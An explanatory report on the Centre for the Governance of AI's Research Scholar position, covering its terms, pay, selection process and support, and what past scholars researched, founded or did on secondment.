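# The GovAI Research Scholar position: terms, selection, work and later careers

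## What the position is and what a scholar is offered

The Research Scholar position is a fixed 12-month visiting post at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation with offices in London and staff in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It is for people building careers in AI governance, the study and practice of the laws, policies, company rules and international arrangements that shape how people develop and use AI. GovAI does not renew the contract, but a scholar can apply for a longer-term job there when the year ends.

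Scholars have a good deal of freedom in how they use that year. In its job listing of 21 July 2026, *Research Scholar* (2026), GovAI suggests activities such as writing academic papers or policy memos, briefing policymakers, convening people around a pressing question and starting a new organisation. GovAI adds that some of its "most impactful" scholars spent most of their time on applied work. It gives no measure of impact there, but the remark suggests that people who don't want to write papers can still apply.

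### GovAI in brief

GovAI has pursued its mission since 2016, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). It was based at the University of Oxford until 2021. Ben Garfinkel, then acting director, wrote in his review of that year that leaving the university gave GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and programme development. The scholar post appeared some time after the departure. After leaving Oxford, GovAI worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends a project its legal status and handles much of its administration. It became independent in 2024, as a US charity with a British subsidiary, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In April 2025 it moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London.

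Philanthropic donors fund GovAI's work. As of spring 2024, the largest was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy also gave money in 2025. GovAI's spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. The 2025 figure, from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), includes the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. GovAI acknowledged in both its 2024 and 2025 publications that it relied on a few donors and wanted more.

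### Where the post sits among GovAI's programmes

GovAI takes researchers at three levels. The Seasonal Fellowship lasts three months and helps people enter AI governance, whether they are starting out or already have a track record in a neighbouring field. Seasonal Fellows do a project and attend seminars and question sessions with experts. The Research Scholar post lasts a year. GovAI asks Scholars for some familiarity with AI governance and some expertise in a relevant domain, but sets no educational requirement. Research Fellows are longer-term staff on two-year renewable contracts who have significant experience of AI governance research and take part in GovAI's core research.

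The middle level overlaps slightly with a newer scheme, the Entrepreneur-in-Residence role, which GovAI was also advertising by November 2026. This is a one-year salaried post for people who want to found an organisation or project, and it comes with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. Until then, GovAI had sought founders among its scholar applicants. It still welcomes them in the July 2026 scholar listing, but that position comes with no seed funding.

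The scholar post is the newest of the three levels, but its exact start date is uncertain. A GovAI opportunities page from about early 2022 advertised Research Fellow jobs and three-month fellowships but no scholar post. By spring 2024, GovAI was describing where members of the "first cohort" had gone next. Since the term is 12 months, they would have started between early 2022 and spring 2023. The more likely year is 2022, because by spring 2024 Lennart Heim, a specialist in the computing power behind AI, had been a Seasonal Fellow, then a scholar, then a staff researcher, and had left for the think tank RAND.

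### How many scholars there are

| Period | Research Scholars | Seasonal Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 12 |
| 2023 | 13 (start of 2023 to spring 2024) | 24 |
| 2024 | 14 | 36 |
| 2025 | 15 | 81 |
| 2026 (plan) | 18–20 | about 100 |

The rows for scholars overlap because someone whose year runs from July to June counts in two calendar years, so adding the figures would overstate how many people have held the post. The first figure also covers more than a calendar year. GovAI names 11 new scholars in its report on 2025, which suggests that about four of that year's 15 had carried over from 2024.

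The scholar programme has therefore stayed almost the same size, while the Seasonal Fellowship more than tripled in two years. Garfinkel's opening note to the annual report says that GovAI accepted its "largest-ever cohort" of year-long visitors in 2025, but the chapter on talent describes the programme as comparable in size to the previous year. These can both be true, since the first refers to people accepted and the second to people supported during the year. The note also gives the number of Seasonal Fellows as 74, while the chapter gives 81. GovAI does not explain the difference, but 81 fits its claim of a 125% increase on 2024.

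At the start of 2025 GovAI also planned to expand the scholar programme in step with its research teams, but the annual count rose by only one, so the more ambitious target for 2026 is worth checking. That target of 18 to 20 covers everyone GovAI supports during the year, including scholars who finished before November. GovAI's *Team* page listed 14 Research Scholars and one Senior Research Scholar on 26 November 2026. Tom Reed and Zaheed Kara, who were among the newest arrivals when GovAI wrote its 2025 report at the start of 2026, were no longer listed as scholars (Kara had become a Research Fellow). Including them brings the total to 17. Seven other scholars from the 2025 intake had also left the list by then. If at least one of them stayed into 2026, GovAI reached 18, so it very probably met the lower end of its target.

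### Supervision and support

A member of GovAI's team or wider network supervises each scholar, typically in a weekly meeting. The scholar also has a mentor, who may be an outside expert or another member of staff. One of GovAI's Research Managers, who support researchers and help run their projects, provides further guidance. Colleagues comment on the scholar's work at regular work-in-progress sessions.

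That is more than GovAI promised two years earlier. *Research Scholar (General)*, from the 2024 hiring round, offered a mentor from inside the organisation and weekly or fortnightly supervision, depending on how busy the supervisor was. It did not mention a Research Manager. *Research Scholar*, the listing for the early 2025 round, widened the pool of mentors to GovAI's outside network and added support from a Research Manager.

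These changes followed a plan from spring 2024, when GovAI wrote that it intended to experiment with the programme's structure. It was considering more guidance and formal learning, and it wanted to tie scholars more closely to existing workstreams, its term for standing lines of research such as risk management. It hoped scholars would get more hands-on experience and better chances to do work with direct effects.

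GovAI did provide guidance. During 2024 it hired Stephen Clare as a Research Manager whose duties included supporting the scholar cohorts. By 2026 another Research Manager, Will Taylor, was working on the hiring and development of scholars and fellows, according to GovAI's staff profile. The later listings don't mention anything like the seminar series that Seasonal Fellows attend. The closest they come to formal learning is a professional development budget of £5,000 a year, which scholars can spend on training of their choice.

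Scholars can join a workstream's research, but nothing in the terms obliges them to, and the evidence is mixed on whether GovAI expects it. GovAI reorganised its research around workstreams in 2024 and later linked the scholar programme's planned growth to the growth of these workstreams. Two of the 2025 scholars, Aidan Homewood and John Lidiard, co-wrote a paper on company safety policies with Jonas Freund, who leads the Risk Management Team. In the July 2026 round, some workstreams also set applicants a second work test, a paid task that resembles the job. This suggests that GovAI was recruiting for particular teams, although scholars and Research Fellows share one application and the extra test may have been mainly for Research Fellow applicants. However, GovAI tells prospective scholars that they can pursue their career development "as you see fit", and it mentions contributing to core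 workstreams only when describing Research Fellows.

Since July 2026, GovAI has also listed helping to assess candidates for its fellowships and research posts among the things a scholar's year may involve.

### Pay, location and visas

GovAI's terms changed from round to round, and two versions were in circulation in July 2026.

| | 2024 listing | Early 2025 listing | GovAI's own page, stored 26 July 2026 | Listing of 21 July 2026 |
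|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical UK pay | £60,000–75,000 (Oxford) | £75,000–90,000 (London) | £75,000–95,000 (London) | £75,000–103,500 (London) |
| Typical Washington pay | $85,000–115,000 | not given | $100,000–150,000 | $100,000–165,000 |
| Preferred location | Flexible; Oxford for some roles | London | London or Washington | London or Washington |
| Visa sponsorship | UK and US | UK and US | UK; US only in exceptional cases | UK; US only in exceptional cases |
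| Annual budgets | £5,000 wellbeing; commuting | £5,000 wellbeing; travel | £5,000 wellbeing; £5,000 professional development; about $500 a month for remote staff's desk space | £5,000 wellbeing; £5,000 professional development; £5,000 childcare; £4,500 for remote staff's desk space |

Every column includes health, dental and vision insurance, a 10% employer pension contribution, extended parental leave, flexible hours and 33 days of paid holiday, including public holidays. For staff in the United States, the July 2026 listing replaces the wellbeing budget with a higher salary.

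GovAI does not date every listing, so the dates need some care. The 2024 general listing has the same pay as its companion for technical researchers, GovAI's *Research Scholar (Technical Research)* (2024), which had a deadline of 7 July 2024. The early 2025 listing mentions the upcoming move from Oxford to London and fits the round that GovAI announced on X on 29 January 2025. In July 2026, GovAI's *Research Scholar* page, which said applications would open at the end of the month, still showed the lower pay ranges five days after the higher ones had appeared on a job board. The job board Escape the City also had the higher ranges in its copy of GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026), along with the closing date of 16 August. The higher ranges are the better guide to what applicants in that round could expect.

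On that basis, the bottom of the UK range rose by a quarter between 2024 and 2026 and the top by 38%. Part of the increase is probably due to the move, since GovAI set the 2024 range for Oxford and said that it adjusted salaries for more expensive cities. The move cannot explain the increase in Washington, where the bottom of the range rose by about 18% and the top by 43%. Salaries within each range depend on experience. GovAI pays more in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area, and says that salary may be negotiable if it would otherwise stop a candidate from accepting.

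Scholars do not have to live near an office. In 2024 GovAI reported that a slight majority of its scholars had chosen to work from outside the United Kingdom, and it remains open to other locations. However, it would ideally like scholars who plan to focus on one government's policies to live near that government, which for US federal policy means Washington. It also wants people who will manage projects or launch initiatives to work from one of its offices, and some supervisors prefer their scholars to work from the same office as they do.

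GovAI has narrowed its visa support. In 2024 and early 2025 it told applicants that it could sponsor visas in both the United Kingdom and the United States. By July 2026 it still offered sponsorship in the United Kingdom, but in the United States it would do so only in exceptional cases. It gave no reason for the change, which came as it was expanding in Washington and planning a new office there. The American side of the programme is therefore growing mainly for people who already have the right to work in the United States. Other applicants would normally have to work in London or ask GovAI whether they could work remotely from elsewhere.

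## How scholars are chosen

GovAI hires scholars in open rounds, about two a year since 2024. For part of that time it advertised the post in several tracks, each aimed at one kind of work, though the tracks mattered less than their titles suggest.

### The tracks

The earliest trace of separate tracks for scholars is probably in GovAI's *Research Fellows*, an undated listing from its years in Oxford. *Research Fellows* advertised the longer-term job but also invited applications for scholar posts on a "general track or policy track". By the round that closed on 17 March 2024, GovAI also offered a technical version, and a jobs blog reposted the listing as *Research Scholar (Technical Research) at Centre for the Governance of AI* (2024). The same round included a US policy version based in Washington, which On Think Tanks listed as *Research Scholar (US Policy)*.

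The next round closed on 7 July 2024 and had three listings. In the general listing, GovAI did not single out a specialism and welcomed work on topics from AI regulation to forecasting.

In the policy listing, GovAI sought people who would focus on US policy and work mainly from Washington. It suggested questions such as what sensible federal regulation of the most capable AI models might look like, and whether US-led export controls would have their intended effects. GovAI's policy work was still mostly British, but it was considering a Washington unit. A scholar there could advise on whether to create the unit and might help set it up after the year ended, so the policy track could have led to a longer-term job for the right person.

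The technical listing was for people with strong technical backgrounds. GovAI explained that most AI governance researchers lack the expertise to answer certain questions that matter for policy, such as whether a shortage of data will limit AI progress, or whether the use of computing power can be monitored without intruding much on privacy.

GovAI stated in the general and policy listings that one application form and one process covered every scholar listing. All three listings gave the same 11 selection criteria. GovAI looked for extra expertise in people who wanted to do a particular kind of work, whichever listing they had read. The tracks were therefore part of a single programme and indicated what GovAI was keen to find that season. GovAI gave no sign of reserving places for any of them.

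By the round that opened in January 2025, GovAI had switched to a single listing that named eight topics, including company safety frameworks, threat modelling (working out how AI could cause a particular harm) and the governance of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 GovAI no longer listed agent governance separately and described six main areas: risk management, threat modelling, economics, geopolitics, regulation of the most capable models, and technical governance.

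GovAI added four interests to its topic list in 2026. Three of them match areas it had said at the start of that year it wanted to expand into: the automation of AI research, governments' own use of AI, and society's resilience to AI's harms. The list is thus a fair guide to where GovAI hopes to grow, though applicants can propose other topics.

### What GovAI looks for

In the July 2026 listing, GovAI sets five essential qualifications:

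- a strong interest in shaping AI's lasting effects for the better
- a record of excellent work or impressive results
- some knowledge of AI governance as a field
- some expertise in a subject that bears on it
- a compelling explanation of how the position would help the applicant have a large impact

It also lists qualities that successful candidates will probably have, including self-direction, the ability to judge projects by their impact, intellectual honesty, openness to feedback, and good communication and collaboration.

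Nearly all of this was already in the 2024 and early 2025 listings, in a single list of 11 items. The main change is that GovAI now separates what it requires from what it hopes for. It also made a smaller change of substance by dropping the phrase "typically research outputs", which earlier listings used to describe excellent work. Someone whose best work is an event series or a new organisation now meets the criterion as written, which fits GovAI's openness to applied candidates.

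GovAI has no educational requirement for research scholars. It has hired people from computer science, political science, public policy, economics, history, philosophy and law, and from government, industry and civil society. GovAI says the most promising candidates usually have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience, but it has also hired scholars with less.

The fifth qualification is the least familiar, and GovAI doesn't say what would satisfy it. Its wording is about the position, so a good research idea is not enough on its own. An applicant also has to explain how a supervised year at GovAI would build on what they can do now, and what it would enable them to achieve afterwards. For example, a lawyer who hopes to work for a regulator might say that she knows product safety law but has no contacts or publications in AI policy, and that a year of writing and briefing would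 give her both. She would have a weaker case if she could do the work equally well in her present job. This reading is inferred from GovAI's wording, but it fits a post whose stated purpose is career development.

### The selection stages

| | 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract reasoning assessment | No | No | Yes |
| Paid remote work tests | One | One | One or two |
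| Interviews | Usually one | Two | Two |
| Reference checks | For everyone interviewed | For everyone interviewed | Yes, alongside interviews |

The process has become longer. In 2024, an applicant could receive an offer after a form, a test and one conversation. In the summer 2026 round, an applicant had to pass at least five stages to get one, counting the two interviews separately and leaving out references.

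Selection starts with a written application, which can show what applicants have done and whether they understand the field. It is also the natural place for them to explain impact. It is poor evidence of how well they work unaided, since friends, colleagues or an AI model may have improved the text.

Applicants next take the abstract reasoning assessment, which GovAI introduced at some point after the early 2025 listing. Such tests usually ask people to find the rule behind unfamiliar patterns. They can help compare applicants from very different fields, because a historian and a programmer face the same problems. But they don't measure knowledge of AI governance, and they measure very little of someone's ability to choose worthwhile questions or write clearly. GovAI doesn't name the test or give a pass mark, so applicants can't tell how much it counts. GovAI also doesn't explain why it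 added the test, but one likely reason is the number of applications, since a short test takes much less time to mark than an essay.

The work test resembles the job more than any other selection stage does. Applicants do it remotely, and GovAI pays them for it, which makes it easier for people who can't afford to work unpaid. Some workstreams set a second test. Because reviewers have a new piece of work to judge, they rely less on the prestige of an applicant's university or employer. But a task that takes hours or even days can't show whether someone will keep a project going for a year with a weekly meeting, which is much of a scholar's job. The test may also suit researchers better than would-be founders or event organisers, and GovAI doesn't say whether it adapts the task for them.

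The process ends with two interviews and reference checks. GovAI values openness to feedback, and in an interview it can question a candidate's plans and see how they respond to criticism. But interviews favour people who talk well under pressure. References can correct for that, because a former manager has seen the candidate over months, though candidates generally suggest their own referees.

GovAI's own people do at least part of the judging. *Hiring Associate*, GovAI's 2026 advertisement for a job in its recruitment team, lists following up with the internal reviewers who grade candidates as one of the duties. Research Fellows and current scholars may help to assess applicants for scholar posts. People who know the work therefore look at the applications, though this could also favour candidates who resemble those already there.

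Shortly before the summer 2026 round, GovAI wrote that recommendations from its network had "always been one of our best routes to strong candidates". It has a form for suggesting people, and it contacts those suggested and encourages them to apply. GovAI doesn't mention letting recommended candidates skip any stage, so their advantage seems to be hearing about the post and being urged to apply.

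GovAI has also changed the wording it uses to encourage applications. In 2024 and early 2025, it especially invited women, gender minorities, people of colour and people from outside North America and Western Europe to apply. In the July 2026 listing, it welcomes people of all backgrounds and advises them to apply even if they don't perfectly match every qualification, although the listing includes a list headed "essential".

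### One application for two jobs

Since at least July 2024, a single application has covered both the scholar post and the Research Fellow job. In the earlier, undated Oxford listing, GovAI asked would-be Research Fellows for a two-to-five-page explanation of what they might work on. If a promising researcher lacked the experience for that job, GovAI might offer a scholar post instead.

GovAI's criteria for scholars and Research Fellows are similar, but those for fellows are more demanding. GovAI asks for "some" expertise and familiarity from a scholar. In *Research Fellow*, its 2026 listing for the longer job, GovAI asks for established expertise, broad familiarity with the field and a demonstrated ability to produce excellent research. The biggest difference is that a scholar must explain how the position will help them, whereas a Research Fellow needs a compelling research proposal.

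In the scholar listing, GovAI says it "may" also ask candidates for the Research Fellow job to write a detailed research agenda for their first two years, as part of the work-test stage. In the Research Fellow listing it says it will, so candidates for that job can expect to write one. Scholar candidates don't have to, which makes sense for a post that allows a year of exploration.

GovAI doesn't describe how it decides which job to offer applicants who could plausibly do either. The shared form would make it easy to keep offering the scholar post to less experienced researchers, as GovAI did in its Oxford years, but GovAI doesn't promise this in either of the 2026 listings.

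### How strong the competition is

GovAI's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not give the number of applications for the Research Scholar position, so readers cannot calculate an acceptance rate from them. GovAI does report that applications for its Seasonal Fellowship rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025.

In its advertisement for a Hiring Associate, GovAI mentions the challenge of finding "the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications" without naming a programme. If this describes a real round, it is almost certainly one for the Seasonal Fellowship rather than for Research Scholars. Thirty is close to the average size of the three fellowship cohorts in 2025, but twice the number of scholars GovAI supported that year.

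The fellowship numbers are a poor guide to how competitive the scholar post is. In 2025 there were about 220 applications for each Seasonal Fellow GovAI hosted. With 11 new scholars that year, the scholar post would have needed roughly 2,400 applications to be equally selective. It may have had fewer, because it requires a year's commitment and some knowledge of the field, while the fellowship is open to newcomers. However, the full year's salary could attract more applicants, as could the post being open to people who have already completed a fellowship. The only firm evidence is the small number of places, which suggests that a good applicant can easily miss out.

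### The 2026 rounds and the next one

GovAI probably held two scholar rounds in 2026. The evidence for the first is a page on a third-party careers site, Career Aid Hub's *GovAI in the UK*, which gives a deadline of 15 February. The source is weak, but the date is plausible because it was a Sunday, like GovAI's other scholar deadlines since March 2024, and GovAI had opened a round at about the same time the year before.

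In the second round, GovAI accepted scholar applications until the end of 16 August 2026, the same deadline it set for Research Fellows. By early December, its opportunities page listed both posts as closed, with no result for the round and no upcoming opportunities.

If GovAI follows the pattern of the past three years, it will open another round in early 2027, but it has not committed to one. People can register their interest through a form on the same page. The selection process may have changed by then, because in November GovAI was recruiting a Head of Hiring, whose job includes helping to shape how it finds and assesses candidates.

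## What scholars do during the year

Most of the scholars whose work is public have written papers or reports. Some have also worked inside government, managed an international project or founded an organisation. GovAI's publication lists don't show which authors were scholars at the time, and permanent staff and outsiders also co-wrote many of the papers. To work out what scholars did, a reader has to compare those lists with GovAI's staff lists and the publication dates.

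### Backgrounds

In May 2024 GovAI listed nine scholars, with short biographies.

| Scholar | Background | Focus at GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Jide Alaga | Politics and philosophy graduate; research on preventing AI misuse | Company policies for developing and releasing frontier AI |
| Ben Bucknall | Mathematics and computational science | Technical questions that matter for policy |
| Alan Chan | Final-year PhD student in machine learning | AI agents |
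| Ben Clifford | Start-up founder; sales and product management | Practical projects |
| Claire Dennis | US diplomat; consultant at the United Nations | International governance and sharing AI's benefits |
| John Halstead | Doctorate in political philosophy; worked for a TV company and non-profits | AI misuse and cost-benefit analysis |
| Leonie Koessler | Law graduate; worked for the German government | EU AI Act and risk thresholds |
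| Oliver Ritchie | Adviser to ministers at the UK Treasury | UK AI policy |
| Peter Wills | Doctoral student in law; former clerk at the Supreme Court of Canada | Legal responsibility for harm involving AI |

Four of the nine had worked for a government, a court or the United Nations, and only Chan and Bucknall had mainly technical backgrounds. GovAI said at the time that it wanted more scholars with technical expertise and more with experience setting up projects.

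Eleven people joined in 2025: James Coates, Rebecca Hersman, Aidan Homewood, Zaheed Kara, John Lidiard, Kamile Lukosiute, Peter McIntyre, Amelia Michael, Liam Patell, Tom Reed and Bhuvana Sudarshan. GovAI's annual report names them but doesn't describe their earlier careers, so they can't be compared in the same way. The topics it lists for that year's scholars include US policy, national security and threat modelling, none of which GovAI had mentioned in its equivalent summary for 2024. GovAI hired two scholars in 2025 specifically to inform US policy decisions. The group also varied in seniority, since Hersman later appeared on the staff list as a Senior Research Scholar.

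### Research

GovAI's listings give technical AI governance as an example of what scholars have achieved. This almost certainly refers to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues. Bucknall was a scholar in May 2024, and the paper came out between April and December of that year. Reuel, the first author, was not on the list of scholars.

In their abstract, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues define the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They say that people often don't know how to handle AI's risks and opportunities, partly because of technical obstacles. For example, a government might want to limit what companies do with large amounts of computing power, but it can't enforce a limit unless it can check how they use their chips. The paper explains why this kind of technical work matters and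 sorts an admittedly incomplete list of unsolved problems into a taxonomy. Technical researchers can use it to find problems whose solutions would be useful to policymakers.

In the early 2025 listing, GovAI credited past scholars with helping to "create" this field. By July 2026 it had changed the verb to "define", which is easier to defend because researchers were already testing models and studying the control of computing power before the paper appeared. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues added a definition and a map of the field.

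Alan Chan's work on AI agents is an example of technical governance. He was the first of 12 authors of *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). GovAI counted the paper among its output up to March 2024 and listed him as a scholar shortly afterwards. Chan and colleagues were concerned that people were delegating more tasks to agents while outsiders had little information about who was using the agents, where and why. According to the abstract in GovAI's report, they assessed three measures: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. A shop could use an identifier to recognise that a customer is an AI system, and investigators could consult a log after something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues also considered the risk that collecting this information could reduce privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds it.

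#### Comparing data centres in the US and the UAE

Amelia Michael's contribution is easier to see because she was the sole author of *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, which GovAI published on 22 December 2025. She had joined that year, so she would still have been within her 12-month term unless she left early.

Large American cloud companies were increasingly interested in building data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Michael asked whether it was cheaper to build there than in the United States. She estimated the cost of building and operating a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each country. If the site drew 100 megawatts all year, it would use 876 gigawatt-hours, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour would change the annual electricity bill by almost $9 million.

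According to GovAI, Michael found that total costs were similar in the United States and the UAE. The United States had cheaper energy, a more hospitable natural environment and a strong domestic data centre industry. Its main disadvantages were higher building construction costs and delays in getting permits. She concluded that if these estimates are roughly right, inherently lower costs don't explain why companies are going to the UAE. They may be attracted by subsidies or expect costs there to fall. They may also hope that investing will bring them other business, or want a fallback in case their American projects run late.

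Michael treats the estimates as provisional because public data were sparse and the UAE had no completed data centre of 100 megawatts or more to check them against. Her model also leaves out differences in how long very large sites must wait for a grid connection. These could matter a great deal, because a company that waits an extra year for electricity loses a year of income from the site, even if construction and running costs are identical. If connections are faster in the UAE, the country has an advantage that the model doesn't include.

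#### Checking whether companies follow their own rules

Aidan Homewood worked more closely with GovAI's Risk Management Team. He was the lead author of *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which appeared around the middle of 2025. His co-authors included John Lidiard, Jonas Freund and GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel. GovAI doesn't give the scholars' start dates, so Homewood and Lidiard may have done some of the work before their year began.

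In a safety framework, a company states which risks it won't accept and how it will avoid them. Outsiders usually can't see whether the company has run the tests it promised or acted on the results. Homewood and colleagues examined how independent parties could check, and GovAI says they developed frameworks for these compliance reviews. The reviews only cover whether a company kept its promises, so a company that promised very little could still pass.

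Homewood also co-wrote a paper on that second problem, the content of the promises. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Sophie Williams, Homewood and three colleagues, analyses company policies that take account of what rivals have released. Some approaches would let a company weaken its protections because a competitor's model was already available, on the grounds that one more risky model adds little danger once a similar one is out. Williams and colleagues identified concerns with this reasoning. One obvious danger is that several companies could each cite the others as a reason to lower their standards.

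A paper by a scholar may come from work done outside the scholar year. Tom Reed, for example, co-wrote STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Judging by the order of GovAI's publication list, the paper came out before an October 2025 report. Reed was one of the last three scholars to join that year, so he may well have done the work in another role.

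#### The 2023 report on open-sourcing

When GovAI advertised the post in 2024, it also mentioned an "influential report on the benefits and risks of open-source AI". This was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which had 22 authors. GovAI confirms that the lead author, Elizabeth Seger, is a former scholar, and the wording of its listing implies that she was one when she worked on the report.

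Seger and colleagues accepted that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits, but argued that the risks of releasing some highly capable models likely to arrive soon might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They also looked for other ways to achieve what people value about open-source software. In spring 2024 GovAI said that negotiators had referred to their report during the final talks on the EU AI Act, and that it was the basis for a forthcoming report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

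The report assessed models that did not yet exist in 2023, so it can't settle whether a company should release a particular model today. GovAI's researchers have since worked on what to do once powerful models are widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They proposed that society also prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

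In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Freund and Markus Anderljung, now GovAI's principal researcher, examined the related problem of how to regulate companies that modify someone else's model. Modifying a model is easier when it is open. Williams was probably a scholar when the paper appeared in early 2025, since she joined after May 2024 and became a Research Fellow during 2025.

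### Policy work and secondments

GovAI offers secondments to scholars who want direct experience of policymaking. A scholar on secondment works inside another organisation, part-time or full-time, while still holding the GovAI post. The scholar helps with the host's own work rather than sending advice to officials.

The main British host has been the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy. In 2023 the UK government was organising the first global AI Safety Summit and setting up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. GovAI says that it wrote memos for British policymakers and provided secondees, who gave the department expertise and extra staff time to carry out plans. At least one of the secondees was a scholar, described in GovAI's 2024 listing as using the year to take part in policymaking part-time.

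GovAI began hosting two secondees to the OECD in 2024. They supported its Strategic Foresight Unit, which helps governments think about long-term changes, and the arrangement continued in 2025. GovAI mentions the OECD when it describes secondments for scholars, but it calls the secondees "staff members" and doesn't name them, so some may have held posts other than Research Scholar.

GovAI gives few details of what individual secondees produced, which makes the programme harder to judge. This kind of work may also have drawbacks for the scholars. Much of what officials write is never published, so a scholar can spend months on useful work and have only a reference to show a future employer. A full-time secondment also leaves little time for independent research.

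Oliver Ritchie wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a report on the UK's approach to AI regulation, with Anderljung and Tom Rachman. According to GovAI, the report traces how British policy developed and proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI. Ritchie was already a scholar in May 2024 and the report came out around the middle of 2025, so his year may have ended before publication.

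Leonie Koessler, another scholar on the May 2024 list, had helped to explain regulation by principles in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a five-author paper led by Freund, who then published as Jonas Schuett. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, whereas a rule might require a company to test for dangerous abilities using a particular procedure. Principles are easier to apply to technology that changes quickly, but they leave more room for argument about whether a company has complied. *From Principles to Rules* recommends deciding where each requirement should fall between a principle and a rule, and being ready to change that over time.

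Scholars can evidently move some way from the topic they are known for. According to his May 2024 biography, Peter Wills was studying how tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, should assign responsibility when AI systems are involved. His sole-authored paper of early 2025, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, is about public oversight instead. Wills described supervision as a potentially good way to manage risks while leaving room for innovation.

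### Managing projects and founding organisations

Ben Clifford's main achievement was managing other people's research. He was project manager for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an assessment involving thirty countries and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The team presented the report at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. GovAI listed Clifford as a scholar that same month, so the work very probably overlapped with his year. He helped Bengio and the scientists who wrote the report finish it in time for the summit, which meant coordinating many authors and government participants. His years of running sales teams and a start-up probably prepared him for this better than a doctorate would have.

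He also wrote an explainer on techniques for preventing AI misuse and worked with the UK government on its summit and safety institute. GovAI doesn't say whether he did the government work on secondment.

Fynn Heide used his time at GovAI to help build an organisation. He co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which offers advice for people who organise international discussions of AI safety. The report, dated 31 October 2023, lists Heide as a GovAI Research Scholar and his two co-authors as staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The three drew on similar past events, their own experience and the literature on track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people who don't represent their governments.

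Heide was putting the same ideas into practice. He and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, on the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Oxford. They then co-founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum started in 2023 with FAR.AI as its fiscal sponsor, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence. Heide had studied AI progress and policy in China as a GovAI scholar, according to FAR.AI's biographical page, *Fynn Heide*. McGurk does not appear to have been a scholar.

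GovAI described the new Safe AI Forum as supporting dialogues between American and Chinese researchers. The forum's *Our mission* gives a broader purpose, which is to promote international collaboration to reduce AI risks, and lists dialogues in Oxford, Beijing and Venice that brought together scientists from around the world. The forum also does research, runs workshops and advises other non-profits. China is still central to its work. On its page *Safe AI Forum*, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offers participants projects with the forum on possible agreements between the United States and China, including ways to verify them.

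Until July 2026 GovAI used these dialogues as its example of an organisation launched by a scholar. In the listing for the round that closed on 16 August, GovAI replaced them with an organisation that builds "safety evaluations and RL environments" for frontier AI companies. A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, and an RL environment supplies the tasks and the scoring.

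The organisation is almost certainly Trajectory Labs. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, GovAI's advertisement for its founders' post, lists Trajectory Labs, with nearly the same description, as a company or project started by alumni of GovAI's programmes. GovAI doesn't name the scholar or scholars behind it. The work is also quite different from Heide's, because it supplies products to the companies whose models raise the safety concerns. That could give the founders direct influence over how those companies test and train models. But training in an environment makes a model better at whatever the environment rewards, so the value for safety depends on which tasks the builders choose.

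### The 2026 scholars

By late November 2026 almost the whole group had changed. GovAI's staff page listed 14 Research Scholars on 26 November, and an undated copy of the page also includes Kara. Of these 15, only Kara and Sudarshan had joined in 2025. The others were Tomás Aguirre, Michela Barbieri, Zachary Bernstein, Jacob Charnock, Edward Foley, Hanna Palya, Zilan Qian, Arjun Ramani, Jake Steckler, Karthik Tadepalli, Pablo Villalobos, Kevin Wei and Cheryl Wu.

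At least one of them had worked on GovAI research before becoming a scholar. Wei co-wrote Chan's paper on visibility and its successor, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025). The later paper proposes shared technical systems outside the agents themselves, such as a way to tie an agent to the person who uses it.

Scholars could join projects like those in GovAI's research plans for 2026. The Risk Management Team planned to study how to audit AI developers and how companies should assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The Threat Modelling Team planned to publish its analyses of how people might use AI to attack an electrical grid, commit cybercrime or create new computer worms. Other researchers planned to track AI's effects on jobs and on what helps workers cope with disruption. GovAI warned that these priorities could change substantially during the year.

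### Choosing a project or joining a team

A scholar who joins one of these teams works with experienced co-authors on a subject where GovAI already has contacts. Homewood co-authored two papers about company safety policies in 2025. GovAI researchers were also giving AI companies feedback on their frameworks that year, so his colleagues already knew the people he was writing for. However, a team's agenda narrows the scholar's choice of questions, and outsiders can't easily tell whose idea was whose when a paper has five or more authors.

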